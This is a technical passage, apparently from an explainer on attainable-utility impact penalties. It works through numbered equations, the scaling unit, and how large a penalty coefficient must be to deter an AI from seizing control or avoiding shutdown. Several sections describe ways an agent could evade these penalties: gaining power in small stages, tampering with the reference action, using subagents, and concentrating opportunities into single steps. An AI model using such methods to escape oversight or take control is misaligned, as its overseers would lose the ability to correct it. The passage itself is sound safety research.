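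Bounded auxiliary rewards limit this drift. If a function gives a reward of at most 1 per step, its attainable utility can't exceed 1/(1 − γ). An agent that can already attain half of that maximum can at most double its unit, while one that starts at 1% could increase its unit 100-fold. The drift is therefore worst when designers choose λ for a very weak agent and keep the same value as the agent gains power.

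The mild-action unit can shrink or grow as the robot becomes more capable. Suppose moving a pallet changes the robot's attainable utility by 0.5, so that a gain of 10 counts as 20 units. A more capable robot might be able to put the pallet back with almost no effort. Moving it would then change attainable utility by only 0.05, and the same gain would count as 200 units. But the robot might also learn to use pallets in ways that nobody had thought of, so that moving one changes its attainable utility by 5. The gain would then count as only 2 units. Designers would have to predict which will happen, and that depends on skills the robot doesn't have yet.

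The impact unit shrinks if the agent gets better at making paperclips. Suppose the unit is 0.001 and N is 100. A plan that changes attainable utility by 0.05 uses 50 units and incurs a penalty of 0.5. The agent then finds a way to make a paperclip with a tenth of the energy, and the unit falls to 0.0001. The same plan now uses 500 units and incurs a penalty of 5, which is more than any task can earn, so the agent stops doing useful work.

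TurnTrout expected a milder outcome. If an agent had a solar system's worth of computing hardware, the unit would change along with the penalties it divides, so the scaled penalties would stay about the same. The agent might make several times as many paperclips on the same penalty budget by using it better. This works if growth changes the effect of every action by about the same proportion, but not if the penalty for making paperclips falls and other penalties don't.

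The running minimum keeps the impact unit from rising. This prevents the kind of weakening that affects the do-nothing total, but it also makes every decrease permanent. If the agent underestimates the unit by a factor of 10 even once, its budget stays at a tenth of the intended size until somebody raises N.

Raising N to make up for a smaller unit is safe only if the unit stays small, because the allowance is N times the unit. For the agent whose unit fell from 0.001 to 0.0001, raising N from 100 to 1,000 restores the original allowance of 0.1. Without a running minimum, the unit could later return to 0.001, and the allowance would then be 1, ten times what the designers meant to permit.

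### Units near zero

Dividing by a small number makes the result large and unreliable. In the example with the table, subtracting 0.5 per step from the auxiliary rewards would bring the do-nothing total to zero, leaving the penalty undefined. A mild action can also have a penalty of zero if it changes none of the attainable utilities the designers chose to measure.

Small units also magnify errors. Turner and colleagues prove that an agent that learns its Q-values from experience eventually arrives at the correct penalized reward, provided the unit stays above zero. The error their proof allows in the penalty and the unit shrinks roughly with the square of the smallest unit, so halving the smallest unit means the learned values have to be about four times as accurate.

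A small do-nothing total can help when the agent is about to be switched off, because an action that keeps it running is then a very large change relative to the unit. This protection depends on timing. Turner and colleagues describe an agent that people will switch off unless it disables the switch within two steps. The only auxiliary reward is 1 for every step in which the agent is on. If the agent does nothing for one step, it can still disable the switch at the next, so its do-nothing total stays high. With γ = 0.996, that total is 249, and disabling the switch right away raises it by only 1. At λ = 0.67, the penalty for escaping shutdown would be less than 0.003. Turner and colleagues solve this by comparing longer stretches of acting and doing nothing, so that the shutdown happens within the do-nothing stretch.

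In the 2018 version, if the current impact unit is zero, every action except doing nothing gets a penalty of 1.01. Task utility can't exceed 1, so the agent stops. If a task could have a utility of 10, the agent would act despite the penalty. TurnTrout suggested having the agent signal that its unit is zero, so that people can take it offline. The rule would also stop an agent with perfect control over every particle in the universe. Such an agent could undo anything, so making a paperclip wouldn't change what it could attain, and the unit would be zero.

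### Units the agent can enlarge

A larger unit reduces the penalty on everything the agent does afterwards, so the agent may have a reason to make the unit larger. If the unit is the do-nothing total, the agent can increase it by gaining power in stages. Suppose the agent can attain 100 after doing nothing and wants to reach 1,100. The penalty for gaining 1,000 in one action is 10λ. If the agent gains 100 first, the penalty for that step is λ, and the unit doubles to 200. The penalty for the remaining 900 is then 4.5λ, for a total of 5.5λ. With many very small steps, the total approaches λ times the natural logarithm of 1,100/100, or about 2.4λ. (These figures ignore discounting and assume that the agent keeps the power it has gained if it does nothing.) With a unit fixed at 100, the total would be 10λ no matter how the agent divided up the gain.

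With a mild-action unit, the agent could tamper with the reference action, for example by connecting the paperclip button to a large machine so that pressing the button would have a large effect. The agent would never need to press it, because the unit depends only on what would happen if it did.

TurnTrout proposed a penalty of 1.01 for any action that the agent expects to increase the impact unit. Taking the minimum over 50 similar actions also makes the unit harder to inflate, since the agent would have to tamper with all 50. The running minimum is a stronger safeguard, because once the agent has recorded a small unit, a larger one later has no effect.

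These remedies work poorly for the do-nothing total. Almost any lasting gain in power increases what the agent could attain after doing nothing, so a prohibitive penalty for enlarging the unit would forbid nearly all such gains, including the small ones that useful work requires. A running minimum would remove the benefit of gaining power in stages, but a single near-shutdown could then make the unit permanently too small. If the do-nothing total fell from 100 to 1 for one step because people nearly switched the agent off, the penalty for a gain of 10 would be 10λ from then on, instead of λ/10.

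TurnTrout later wrote that the 2018 post had not explained its main ideas well. The restated argument drops the paperclip device, and the penalty instead applies when the agent becomes more able to maximize its own utility function. The corresponding version of AUP divides the penalty by how much the agent would lose by doing nothing for one step, a unit that scales with the task reward.

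## Power measured in the agent's own reward

Turner arrived at the own-reward penalty, which applies when an agent gets better at its own task, in 2020. He was asking whether AUP would hold up against an agent smart enough to work out the best plan for any reward function instantly. He started from a version with one auxiliary function, which he called equation 1:

R(s, a) − λ × |Q_aux(s, a) − Q_aux(s, ∅)| ÷ Q_aux(s, ∅)

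Turner's example of an auxiliary function is survival, which gives a reward of 1 for every step the agent is switched on. It looks like a good stand-in for power because gathering resources, avoiding shutdown and taking over the world all help an agent stay on. Turner thought this penalty would cover all the classic AI catastrophe scenarios if the comparison were longer, such as comparing waiting a week with acting and then waiting a week.

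### Four changes to the equation

A very capable agent could still get around equation 1. Because it searches for plans that do well on its task without raising its measured power, it will tend to find the unusual cases where measured power differs from real power. Turner imagines the agent building a machine that watches its behavior. If the agent ever starts pursuing survival for its own sake, the machine holds the agent's chances of survival at their original level. The agent could then gain any amount of power for its real task while its attainable utility for survival stayed the same.

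Equation 2 therefore replaces the auxiliary function with the task reward R. From here on, Q and V refer to the task reward:

R(s, a) − λ × |Q(s, a) − Q(s, ∅)| ÷ Q(s, ∅)

Turner argues for penalizing an agent's ability to earn its own reward, R, because an agent seeks power in order to do better at its own task. The penalty then covers any gain in the agent's ability to pursue R. The agent actually maximizes R minus the penalty, but the penalty is never negative, so the maximum penalized reward it can collect is never more than the maximum R it can collect. Limiting the maximum R therefore also limits the maximum penalized reward.

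Equation 2 has an obvious fault. A Q-value includes the reward for the current step, so an agent that makes one paperclip now, with no effect on what it can do later, incurs a penalty for the paperclip. Equation 3 compares only the values of the states that follow. Writing V(after a) for the expected value of the next state,

R(s, a) − λ × |V(after a) − V(after ∅)| ÷ Q(s, ∅)

The agent can now collect any amount of reward in the current step, provided its prospects for later reward stay the same. Evan Hubinger, another AI safety researcher, pointed out that this is safe only if it's safe for the agent to maximize immediate reward.

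Equation 4 changes the unit because the do-nothing total grows as the agent gains power, which weakens the penalty. Turner thought this would happen at the worst time. On a scale of attainable utility from 0 to 1, an agent might get from 0.5 to 0.9 by being more useful to its designers and taking basic security precautions, but getting from 0.9 to 0.99 probably means taking power away from people. If doing nothing leaves the agent where it is, dividing each gain by the do-nothing value gives 0.4/0.5, or 0.8, for the harmless improvement and 0.09/0.9, or 0.1, for the dangerous one.

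Turner also worried that a superintelligent agent's attainable utility might hardly ever change. Such an agent could probably talk or trick its way out of confinement, so even locking it in a box would barely reduce what it could attain. He therefore divided by the disadvantage of inaction, which is what the agent loses if it wastes one step and acts as well as possible afterwards:

V(s) − Q(s, ∅)

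If this is zero, doing nothing is already optimal, and Turner's rule is that the agent does nothing. Equation 5 keeps the new unit and penalizes only increases:

R(s, a) − λ × max(V(after a) − V(after ∅), 0) ÷ (V(s) − Q(s, ∅))

### What each unit does to λ

An invented example shows how much the unit matters. A factory robot has a discount factor of 0.99 and a reward that depends only on its current state. It earns 0.1 per step if it does nothing. At any step it can take over in a single move, after which it earns 1 per step forever without doing anything more.

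After the takeover, the robot's value is 100. If it does nothing for one step, its value is still 99.1, because it can take over at the next step. The measured gain in power is only 0.9, although taking over brings 89.1 more discounted reward than never doing so.

| Unit | Penalty for the takeover | λ needed to deter it | λ needed if all rewards are 10 times as large |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do-nothing total (equation 3) | 0.0092λ | 9,700 | 97,000 |
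| No unit | 0.9λ | 99 | 99 |
| Disadvantage of inaction (equation 5) | 1.01λ | 88 | 880 |

The new unit does what Turner wanted, since the penalty is about 110 times as large as under equation 3. But the row with no unit has an advantage over both of the others, because the same λ still deters the same plan when the task reward is rescaled. The penalty in that row measures power in task reward, so multiplying the task reward by 10 multiplies both the gain and the penalty by 10.

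A penalty measured in the agent's own reward grows in proportion to the task rewards. Dividing it by a unit that is also measured in task reward removes this link. The penalty becomes a ratio that doesn't change when the rewards grow, so designers have to raise λ in proportion, as they do with auxiliary rewards. A unit is useful for auxiliary functions because their scale is arbitrary. An own-reward penalty doesn't have that problem, so here the unit only keeps the penalty from becoming too small.

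### At most about λ per step

When reward depends only on the state, every action in a given state earns the same immediate reward. The gap between two Q-values is then γ times the gap between the values of the next states, and the penalty in equation 5 for an action at least as good as doing nothing becomes

(λ/γ) × (Q(s, a) − Q(s, ∅)) ÷ (V(s) − Q(s, ∅))

The fraction is the action's improvement over doing nothing divided by the largest improvement any action offers. It is 1 for the best action and less for any other, so the penalty can't exceed λ/γ, which is 1.01λ for the robot. Turner says the cap is "generally" λ.

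The penalty can go higher if the reward depends on the action and the agent gives up some immediate reward to gain power. Suppose the best action earns the agent 1 less now than doing nothing would, but raises the value of the next state by 1.02. The disadvantage of inaction is then 0.99 × 1.02 − 1, or 0.0098, and the penalty is 104λ. If the same sacrifice raises the next state's value by 50, the penalty is only 1.03λ. The penalty is therefore about 100 times larger for the much smaller gain, whereas a penalty on power should be larger for the bigger gain.

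A penalty capped at about λ is small compared with the reward a single move can bring. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, one move can increase later reward by as much as γ/(1 − γ), which is 99 when γ = 0.99 and 249 when γ = 0.996. The value of λ would have to be nearly that large for a single penalty to deter the most rewarding move.

The λ needed to deter the robot can also depend heavily on how much work the takeover requires, because later steps can be penalized too. The robot in the example does nothing after taking over, so it incurs only one penalty. If it instead had to issue new orders at every step to keep earning 1, it would incur a penalty of 1.01λ each time, for a discounted total of 101λ, and a λ of 0.88 would be enough to deter it. If the takeover took 50 steps of preparation and then ran by itself, the threshold would be about 1.4. The required λ varies a hundredfold across these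 cases, even though the robot always ends up earning 1 per step.

Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher who discussed the equations with Turner at length, made a stronger claim. He considered a deterministic world where some action always beats doing nothing. The penalty along the best path for R is then λ/γ at each step, and he concluded that the total is infinite, so the agent could never follow that path indefinitely. But he didn't discount the penalties. With discounting, the total is λ/(γ(1 − γ)), the 101λ of the example, and an agent will accept that if λ is low enough. Shah's complaint doesn't depend on the total being infinite, because the agent still incurs the full penalty for doing the best thing available, whatever the task is and whether or not that involves gaining power in any ordinary sense.

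### Work or takeover

Victoria Krakovna, who also works on side effects, expected that an agent with an own-reward penalty would either do nothing or just optimize its reward, depending on λ. The example of the robot that has to issue orders at every step supports her prediction. Suppose the robot also has a third option, ordinary factory work, which earns 0.3 at the next step instead of 0.1.

| Action | Extra discounted reward | Penalty | λ below which it beats doing nothing |
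|---|---|---|---|
| Factory work | 0.198 | 0.22λ | 0.88 |
| Takeover orders | 0.891 | 1.01λ | 0.88 |

Factory work brings less reward than a takeover, and a penalty smaller in the same proportion. The robot therefore does nothing when λ is above 0.88 and takes over when it is below, because the takeover then has the larger net score. No λ makes it strictly prefer factory work. The problem is worse if the takeover needs no upkeep, because deterring it then requires a λ of 88, while the robot still works only if λ is below 0.88.

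These examples are deliberately simple, and there might be a gap between the thresholds in a world where modest plans capture most of the reward early. Krakovna suggested testing this in an environment where the agent can put a strawberry on a plate without taking over the world, do so while taking over the world, or do nothing. A good penalty should produce the first behavior at some λ, and she wanted evidence that the agent wouldn't just switch between the other two.

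### The off-switch test

Turner reported one small test of equation 5, in the grid world with the two-step off-switch. Under equation 1, the agent disables the switch and goes on to the goal at any λ up to 1. Under equation 5, it does so only at λ up to 0.125.

The two thresholds have different causes, so the eightfold difference between them doesn't directly measure an improvement. Under equation 1, the limit comes from the penalty of about λ for reaching the goal, which gives a reward of 1, and the agent incurs hardly any other penalty. Under equation 5, the agent incurs no penalty for reaching the goal but is penalized for the steps it takes along the best route there.

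An empty corridor with no off-switch would give nearly the same result. Suppose the goal is nine steps away. Each of the first eight steps brings the agent closer to its reward and incurs a penalty of about λ, and the ninth incurs none. With a discount factor of 0.996, the walk is worthwhile only if λ is below about 0.12. So a threshold near 0.125 doesn't show that equation 5 penalizes disabling an off-switch more than walking. If the goal were farther away, the threshold would be lower, with or without a switch.

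The level also can't show whether the agent would do anything useful at a safe setting, because people switch the agent off if it leaves the switch alone. Krakovna called the test far from sufficient. Turner called the result a sanity check, agreed that nobody had validated the method thoroughly, and said it was an open question how equation 5 would behave in richer environments.

### Harmless work that takes time

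The corridor is a small example of a more general objection. One reader of Turner's proposal described an agent that can repeat an action that gives a reward of 1 each time and changes nothing. It can instead carry out a project that gives no reward until the last step, then gives more than the repeated action would have given in the same time. The project might be very specific to the task and need hardly any resources.

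Suppose the project takes ten steps and yields a reward of 15. Without discounting, repeating the simple action for ten steps yields 10 with no penalty, because it doesn't change the agent's ability. The project incurs a penalty of about λ at each of its first nine steps, so its net score is about 15 − 9λ. If λ is above about 0.56, the agent keeps repeating the simple action, even though the project wouldn't give it power over anybody.

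Another reader asked how such an agent could make paperclips if all it could do in the next step was move its arm toward the wire. Turner answered that the agent maximizes its total over time, so it can take a step that earns nothing if a large enough reward follows. But he agreed that equation 5 penalizes the agent for moving toward its objective and said this was one reason he wasn't satisfied with the equation.

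He had in mind an agent that works with the resources it already has. He compared it to a factory manager whose boss wants a lot of paperclips this month but will fire him if he increases production capacity or upgrades the machines. The manager can still plan ahead and prevent problems. Shah doubted that the line was clear even in this case, and asked whether the manager could repair a broken machine, make the staff work longer hours, switch to a steel that caused fewer defects, or spread propaganda that led other people to hand over their paperclips.

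People might eventually agree on answers to those questions, but equation 5 can't reflect them. It counts any of these actions as a gain in power if the action improves the agent's prospects compared with doing nothing for one step.

### Making a power gain cheap

Another commenter found a way for the agent to exploit the unit. The unit is the disadvantage of inaction, which depends on the best action available at that moment. If that action is extraordinarily good, the unit is large, and a merely very good action incurs only a small penalty.

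Suppose an action would improve the agent's prospects by 8 compared with doing nothing. If the best available action would improve them by 10, the penalty for taking the lesser one is 0.81λ. If the best would improve them by 80, the penalty for the same gain of 8 is 0.10λ. The agent therefore has a reason to concentrate its opportunities in chosen steps, so that it can gain power when the unit is large.

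An opportunity makes the unit large only if it is about to expire, since otherwise the agent would lose little by waiting a step. To reduce its penalty this way, the agent has to set up a huge one-time opportunity and then let it lapse. The commenter's example was an agent that gives up its ability to colonize distant galaxies in order to gain total control of the Milky Way. That would be a large sacrifice for the agent, but it would not protect anyone living in the Milky Way.

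Turner replied that designers can keep rewards between 0 and 1 and that acceptable plans probably already have an expected reward of at least a fifth of the maximum. For example, the agent might expect a 40% chance that people will let it have 95% of the maximum reward at every step in return for doing what they want. A catastrophic plan could then be at most five times as good, so the agent would have less to gain from such tricks. He wasn't sure what would happen if acceptable plans had a very low expected reward, as they might if a catastrophe were likely anyway.

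Bounding the reward limits how much the penalty can shrink. With γ = 0.99, the best action can improve the agent's prospects by at most 99, so the penalty for the gain of 8 is always at least 0.08λ. That minimum is only a tenth of the 0.81λ penalty that would otherwise apply, so bounding the reward reduces the problem without removing it.

### What is left without the unit

Since the unit causes so much trouble, designers might try leaving it out. Shah worked out what the penalty would then amount to. He assumed a deterministic world in which reward depends only on the state and doing nothing leaves everything exactly as it is. If the agent never does worse than nothing, its penalized reward at step i is

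R(sᵢ) − λ × (V(sᵢ₊₁) − V(sᵢ))

Each later state's value appears twice in the discounted total. The agent pays λV(sᵢ) when it moves into the state, with a weight of γ^(i−1). At the next step it gets the same amount back, with a weight of γ^i, because the next gain is measured from that state. Together these leave a cost of

γ^(i−1) × λ(1 − γ)V(sᵢ)

Apart from a constant that depends only on the starting state, the agent is therefore maximizing the discounted sum of

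R(s) − λ × ((1 − γ)/γ) × V(s)

(Shah's own version has λ(1 − γ)V(s), without the division by γ, which makes a difference of only 1% when γ is 0.99.)

(1 − γ)V(s) is roughly the average reward per step that the agent could earn from state s onward. With γ = 0.99 and λ = 0.5, the penalty for a state with a value of 80 subtracts about 0.4 from the agent's reward for every step it spends there. The penalty therefore discourages the agent from being in a state in proportion to how good that state is for its task.

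Shah saw this as a way of making an agent settle for less, more than as a limit on its power. He compared it to satisficing, in which an agent stops looking once a plan is good enough, and to quantilization, in which it picks at random from the best few percent of its options. He would prefer either method because they are simpler and easier to understand.

The formula also explains why the factory robot's takeover added so little to the penalty. The robot's state has a value of 99.1 before the takeover and 100 afterwards, so the penalty per step rises by less than 1%. Shah's broader objection is that a perfect planner in a predictable world never becomes more able to achieve its goal by following its best plan. Its calculations accounted for the possible takeover from the start, so its attainable utility already included the resulting reward. He therefore preferred auxiliary functions. The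 agent isn't following the best plan for those, so its ability to satisfy them can rise or fall as it acts.

Turner answered that he meant power as people ordinarily judge it, by the opportunities that someone of roughly human intelligence could notice and use. A pile of money is power in this sense even if its owner always knew it was coming. Shah replied that plenty of instructions, such as "be nice" or "follow norms", would make an AI safe if designers could rely on an intuitive reading of them. Turner's case for penalizing power is that it seems easier to define mathematically than niceness. But equation 5 was his attempt at such a definition, and the robot's takeover barely changes the quantity it measures.

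### Whose ability to protect

Krakovna also questioned measuring power in the agent's own reward. The penalty is meant to protect what people can attain, and the agent's reward is usually a poor guide to that. She described an AI that earns reward for each new virus it designs in a laboratory. An own-reward penalty would penalize it for reading biology textbooks, which make it better at its job, but not for letting a virus escape and cause a pandemic, if the pandemic didn't help it design more viruses.

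Turner's defense depends on the catastrophic convergence conjecture, which doesn't cover accidents such as an escaped virus. Krakovna wasn't convinced that a superintelligent system would do damage mainly by seeking power, since pandemics and accidental nuclear war can do enormous harm without anyone taking over.

Turner did not present equation 5 as finished. He told one critic that nobody should put it in an artificial general intelligence, and Stuart Armstrong had already shown him that an agent could evade the measure by restricting its own future actions, such as through a subagent. When Turner completed the series of posts in 2020, he still gave a 65% chance that, for superhuman agents, penalizing gains in the agent's own attainable utility was better than penalizing gains for other goals. He later thought that penalizing the average gain over many goals produced more sensible incentives,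 but he still hoped for a good way to stop an agent from becoming more able to pursue its own goal.

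## How large the coefficient must be to deter a takeover

However designers measure power, λ must be high enough that a takeover is never the agent's best option. If the agent's abilities and rewards stay fixed, designers can find a sufficient value by comparing each catastrophic action with the reference action. The agent prefers the reference action once λ exceeds the catastrophic action's extra reward divided by its extra power.

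The agent may have a better opportunity in one situation than in another, and a single λ has to cover them all. Let U(s, a) be the total task reward the agent expects if it takes action a in situation s, including everything it earns later. Let a₀ be the reference action and Δ(s, a) the scaled power gain. No catastrophic action can beat the reference action if λ is above the largest value of

(U(s, a) − U(s, a₀)) / Δ(s, a)

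over all situations and all catastrophic actions. A lower λ may also work, because a useful plan can beat the takeover before the reference action does, as in the four-plan example.

### The largest ratio and a simpler bound

In *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, Overman and Bayati take the maximum of this ratio over every action except the reference action, so their threshold rules out useful work as well as harm. Their Δ is also more general than a power gain. It takes the distance between each overseer's scores for an action and for the reference action, then adds up these distances across several overseers. If the scores are auxiliary Q-values, the sum is the AUP penalty without its unit.

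An example with invented numbers shows why it matters which actions the maximum covers.

| Situation | Action | Extra reward | Scaled power gain | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factory floor | Repair a machine | 1 | 0.2 | 5 |
| Factory floor | Lock out the operators | 2 | 4 | 0.5 |
| Control of deliveries | Reschedule deliveries | 1.5 | 0.5 | 3 |
| Control of deliveries | Seize the power grid | 8 | 5 | 1.6 |

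The largest ratio for a catastrophic action is 1.6, and the largest for any action is 5. With λ between 1.6 and 3, the agent does useful work in both situations. Between 3 and 5, it still repairs machines but no longer reschedules deliveries, and above 5 it does nothing.

Designers who can't work out every ratio can use a simpler bound from the same paper. B is the largest extra reward that any available action brings compared with the reference action, and κ is the smallest Δ of any harmful action. Every harmful action then satisfies

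(U(s, a) − λΔ(s, a)) − U(s, a₀) ≤ B − λκ

If λ is at least B/κ, the right-hand side is zero or negative, so no harmful action scores higher than the reference action. (The agent has to break ties in favor of the reference action.)

In the example, B is 8 and κ is 4, so the bound is 2. The bound is higher than 1.6 because it combines the reward for seizing the grid with the smaller power gain from locking out the operators, although no single action has both.

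The proof uses B only for harmful actions, so designers can exclude harmless actions from it. If the agent also had a harmless action worth 40, including it would raise the bound from 2 to 10, and the agent would stop repairing machines without becoming any safer.

### Harmful actions with little or no measured power

If a harmful action brings extra reward and its measured power gain is zero, no finite λ deters it. An action with an extra reward of 8 and a Δ of 0 has a net advantage of 8 whether λ is 1 or 1,000,000. Turner's imagined machine for hiding power gains from a survival measure would create this situation. Designers would have to change the measure, because raising λ would only discourage actions whose power gains the measure detects.

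A very small κ causes nearly as much trouble. If seizing the grid increased measured power by only 0.001, λ would have to be 8,000 to deter it, but the agent in the example stops working when λ reaches 5.

Errors in the measurement make κ smaller. Overman and Bayati suppose that each overseer's score can be wrong by a limited amount, and that these limits add up to σ. An error can affect both the score for the action and the score for the reference action, so Δ can be wrong by as much as 2σ. The bound becomes

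B / (κ − 2σ)

where κ is now the smallest Δ that error-free scores would give. With B = 8 and κ = 4, the bound is 2 without errors, 4 when σ is 1, and 40 when σ is 1.9. Once σ reaches 2, there is no guarantee at any λ, because the errors could hide a harmful action completely.

The ratio formula sometimes gives a finite answer when B/κ does not. For example, suppose an agent can steal any fraction of a bank's money, and both the extra reward and the power gain are proportional to the amount stolen. Thefts can be arbitrarily small, so κ is zero and B/κ gives no bound. But the ratio of extra reward to power gain is the same for every theft, so any λ above that ratio deters them all.

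This works because the penalty is proportional to the power gain. If the designers instead penalized the square of the gain, stealing an amount x might bring a net reward of x − λx², which is largest at x = 1/(2λ). Raising λ would make the theft smaller but would never stop it. *CSPO* states the general rule that smooth penalties for breaking a limit, such as squared ones, typically enforce the limit exactly only as the coefficient goes to infinity.

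Designers may also tolerate small harms. Overman and Bayati score harm from 0 to 1 and assume that Δ is at least c times the harm. A λ of B/(cε) then rules out every action with a harm of ε or more. With B = 8 and c = 10, ruling out harms of 0.5 or more takes a λ of 1.6, and lowering the threshold to 0.01 raises λ to 80. A designer worried only about catastrophes can therefore use a much lower coefficient than one who wants to prevent minor harms too, provided Δ does rise with the harm.

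### What an agent gains by avoiding shutdown

These bounds take the extra reward from a takeover as given. In *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question*, Saklakov (2026) calculates it for an agent that earns r at every step while it is running. At each step, people switch the agent off permanently with probability p, after which it earns nothing. The agent can instead take control, which subtracts C from its reward once and lets it run forever. The takeover always succeeds, but the agent does not earn r during the step in which it happens.

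If the agent never takes control, the probability that it is still running after t steps is (1 − p)ᵗ. Its expected discounted reward is

r + γ(1 − p)r + γ²(1 − p)²r + … = r / (1 − γ(1 − p))

If it takes control immediately, it gets

−C + γr + γ²r + … = −C + γr / (1 − γ)

Waiting doesn't make a takeover cheaper or more likely to succeed in this model, so the agent either takes control at once or never does. Taking control pays unless C is at least

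C* = γr / (1 − γ) − r / (1 − γ(1 − p))

With r = 1, p = 0.01 and γ = 0.99, the two terms are 99 and 50.25, so C* is about 48.7. The agent would give up almost 49 steps' worth of reward to remove a 1% risk of shutdown. At γ = 0.999 the terms are 999 and 91, and C* is about 908.

The second agent looks about ten times as far ahead, but its C* is almost 19 times as large because the risk of shutdown reduces a patient agent's possible reward by a larger share. The reduction is about half for the first agent and about 91% for the second.

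An agent that cares little about the future may not want control even if taking over carries no penalty. With γ = 0.5 and a 50% chance of shutdown at each step, C* is −0.33, because the agent values the reward it misses during the takeover more than the extra safety afterwards. Saklakov shows that a takeover without a penalty benefits the agent only when γ is above (1 − √p)/(1 − p), where p is the chance of shutdown at each step. If p is 1%, this threshold is about 0.91.

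### From a cost to a coefficient

A power penalty can supply the cost C. If taking control adds g units of scaled power and has no other cost, then C = λg, and designers need

λ ≥ C* / g

The value of g depends on how power is measured. Suppose survival is the only auxiliary function, and the measure is divided by what the agent could attain after the reference action, which is to carry on without taking control. At γ = 0.99, an agent that takes control can attain 100.

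As with the factory robot, the agent loses little by putting off the takeover for one step and can still attain a total of 99.01. The scaled gain is 0.01, so λ has to be about 4,900. If the designers instead compare the takeover with never taking control, which gives a total of 50.25, the scaled gain is 0.99 and a λ of about 49 is enough.

| γ | C* | Gain, compared with waiting one step | λ needed | Gain, compared with never taking control | λ needed |
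|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 48.7 | 0.010 | 4,900 | 0.99 | 49 |
| 0.999 | 908 | 0.010 | 90,000 | 9.99 | 91 |

With the longer comparison, C* grows almost 19-fold between the two rows, but the λ needed less than doubles because the measured gain grows about tenfold. The λ needed is always slightly less than the reward the agent expects under human control, r/(1 − γ(1 − p)). This reward can't exceed r/p, so in this model a λ of 100 would deter even an extremely patient agent.

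But the model assumes the agent earns the same r per step before and after a takeover, which leaves out a major reason to take over. If taking control let it earn 10 per step, C* at γ = 0.99 would be about 940. The survival measure counts only the steps when the agent is on, so g would still be 0.99, and the λ needed would rise from 49 to about 950.

### A takeover that might fail

Saklakov's agent can't fail, but adding that possibility is simple. Let q be the probability that the takeover succeeds, and suppose that people switch the agent off if it fails. The reward after the takeover then counts only with probability q:

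C* = qγr / (1 − γ) − r / (1 − γ(1 − p))

The next table uses r = 1, p = 0.01 and γ = 0.99, and compares the takeover with never taking control.

| Chance of success | C* | Scaled power gain | λ needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 48.7 | 0.99 | 49 |
| 90% | 38.8 | 0.79 | 49 |
| 75% | 24.0 | 0.50 | 48 |
| 60% | 9.1 | 0.20 | 45 |
| 50% | −0.8 | 0.005 | 0 |

A 25% chance of failure halves C* but barely changes the coefficient needed to deter a takeover. Attainable utility is an expected value, so the chance of failure reduces the measured power gain by almost as much as it reduces the reward. If the designers instead penalized the power the agent would have after a success, the gain would stay at 0.99, and a λ of about 24 would be enough at a 75% chance of success.

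Even without a penalty, the agent prefers to remain under human control if a takeover has less than a 51% chance of success. Good security alone might therefore deter this agent. Security would have to be much better to deter the more patient agent, since at γ = 0.999 a takeover is worth attempting whenever its chance of success is above about 9%.

### Penalties for violations that might not happen

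Overman and Bayati (2025), in *The Oversight Game*, prove a similar result for a penalty on unsafe actions. At each step an AI either acts on its own or asks for help, and a human either trusts it or oversees it. If the AI asks and the human oversees, the human can replace the AI's proposed action or shut the system down. Both players get the same reward, which subtracts λ_viol for every unsafe action, c_ask whenever the AI asks and c_over whenever the human oversees.

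The players could save on asking and overseeing by letting some unsafe actions through. To rule this out, the theorem relies on a margin η. Any pair of policies that isn't completely safe must lead to an unsafe action with a probability of at least η. If a completely safe pair exists, the best pairs are all safe when

λ_viol > (c_ask + c_over) / ((1 − γ)η)

This is because a safe pair loses at most (c_ask + c_over)/(1 − γ), even if it asks and oversees at every step, while an unsafe pair loses at least λ_viol × η on average. The formula has the same structure as B/κ, with the most the players could save replacing B and the smallest probability of a violation replacing κ.

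The players lose λ_viol only when a violation happens, so a policy that causes a violation in one of every hundred runs has an expected penalty of λ_viol/100. If the players lose 0.1 for asking and 0.1 for overseeing, and γ is 0.99, the required penalty is 20/η. That is 20 when every unsafe policy is certain to cause a violation (η = 1) and 2,000 when η is 0.01.

The margin is a strong assumption. If the players can act at random, they can follow a safe policy but take an unsafe action with arbitrarily small probability, so no single η covers every policy. Restricting the theorem to policies that always choose the same action in the same state solves this. A finite game has only finitely many such policies, and at least one of them is optimal.

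The printed proof also ignores the discounting of later violations. A violation that is certain to happen, but only after 200 steps, has a weight of 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 0.13, so the penalty has to be about 150 instead of 20. η therefore has to be a discounted probability. *Safe Value Functions* (Massiani, Heim and colleagues, 2021) includes this discount in its definition of risk. It proves that in a deterministic system with bounded rewards, some finite penalty for failure always makes the best behavior safe wherever failure is avoidable. But the paper adds that designers often can't compute the smallest penalty that works.

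Delay affects the λ needed to deter a takeover only if the agent receives the reward and the penalty at different times. Postponing the whole takeover discounts both equally, so their ratio stays the same. If the agent could collect most of the benefit now and delay the measured power gain by 200 steps, λ would have to be more than seven times as high to deter it.

Nangue Tasse, Love and colleagues (2023), in *ROSARL*, derive another formula of this kind for agents that have to reach a goal without ending up in an unsafe state. Their penalty is

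(R_max − R_min) × D / C

R_max and R_min are the highest and lowest rewards per step, and D is the average time the slowest policy takes to finish. Here, C measures how much the choice of policy affects the chance of ending safely. If R_max - R_min is 1 and D is 100, the penalty is 100 when C is 1 and 10,000 when C is 0.01.

Calculating C and D exactly would mean knowing the results of every policy, so Nangue Tasse and colleagues let the agent estimate the penalty from the values it learns. In an unpredictable environment, the agent raises the penalty each time it ends up in an unsafe state. This method requires failures, so designers can't use it to find the penalty needed to deter a takeover.

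### What designers would have to know

B is the easiest of these quantities to limit. With task rewards between 0 and 1 per step, it is at most 1/(1 − γ), or 100 at γ = 0.99. Designers can enforce this bound without knowing what the agent might plan. The resulting λ may be too high to be useful, though. In the factory example, with κ = 4, λ would be 25, but the agent stops working at λ = 5.

If the task's utility has no upper limit, no fixed penalty is safe, which is why Armstrong and Levinstein wanted it capped. *An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* (2026) considers a different rule, where a violation ends the run and earns nothing. The agent then complies however large the reward for a violation would otherwise have been. But an agent that takes over might also gain control of whatever enforces the rule.

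κ is much harder to establish, because it has to hold for every harmful action, including those nobody has thought of. If testers find 50 harmful actions and the smallest measured power gain among them is 4, they know that κ is at most 4. The bound needs the opposite, a guarantee that κ is at least some amount. A single undiscovered action with a gain of 0.4 would make the required λ ten times as high. Overman and Bayati say that λ is difficult to choose in advance, partly because it depends on how reliable the overseers are, and they adjust it from observed outcomes instead.

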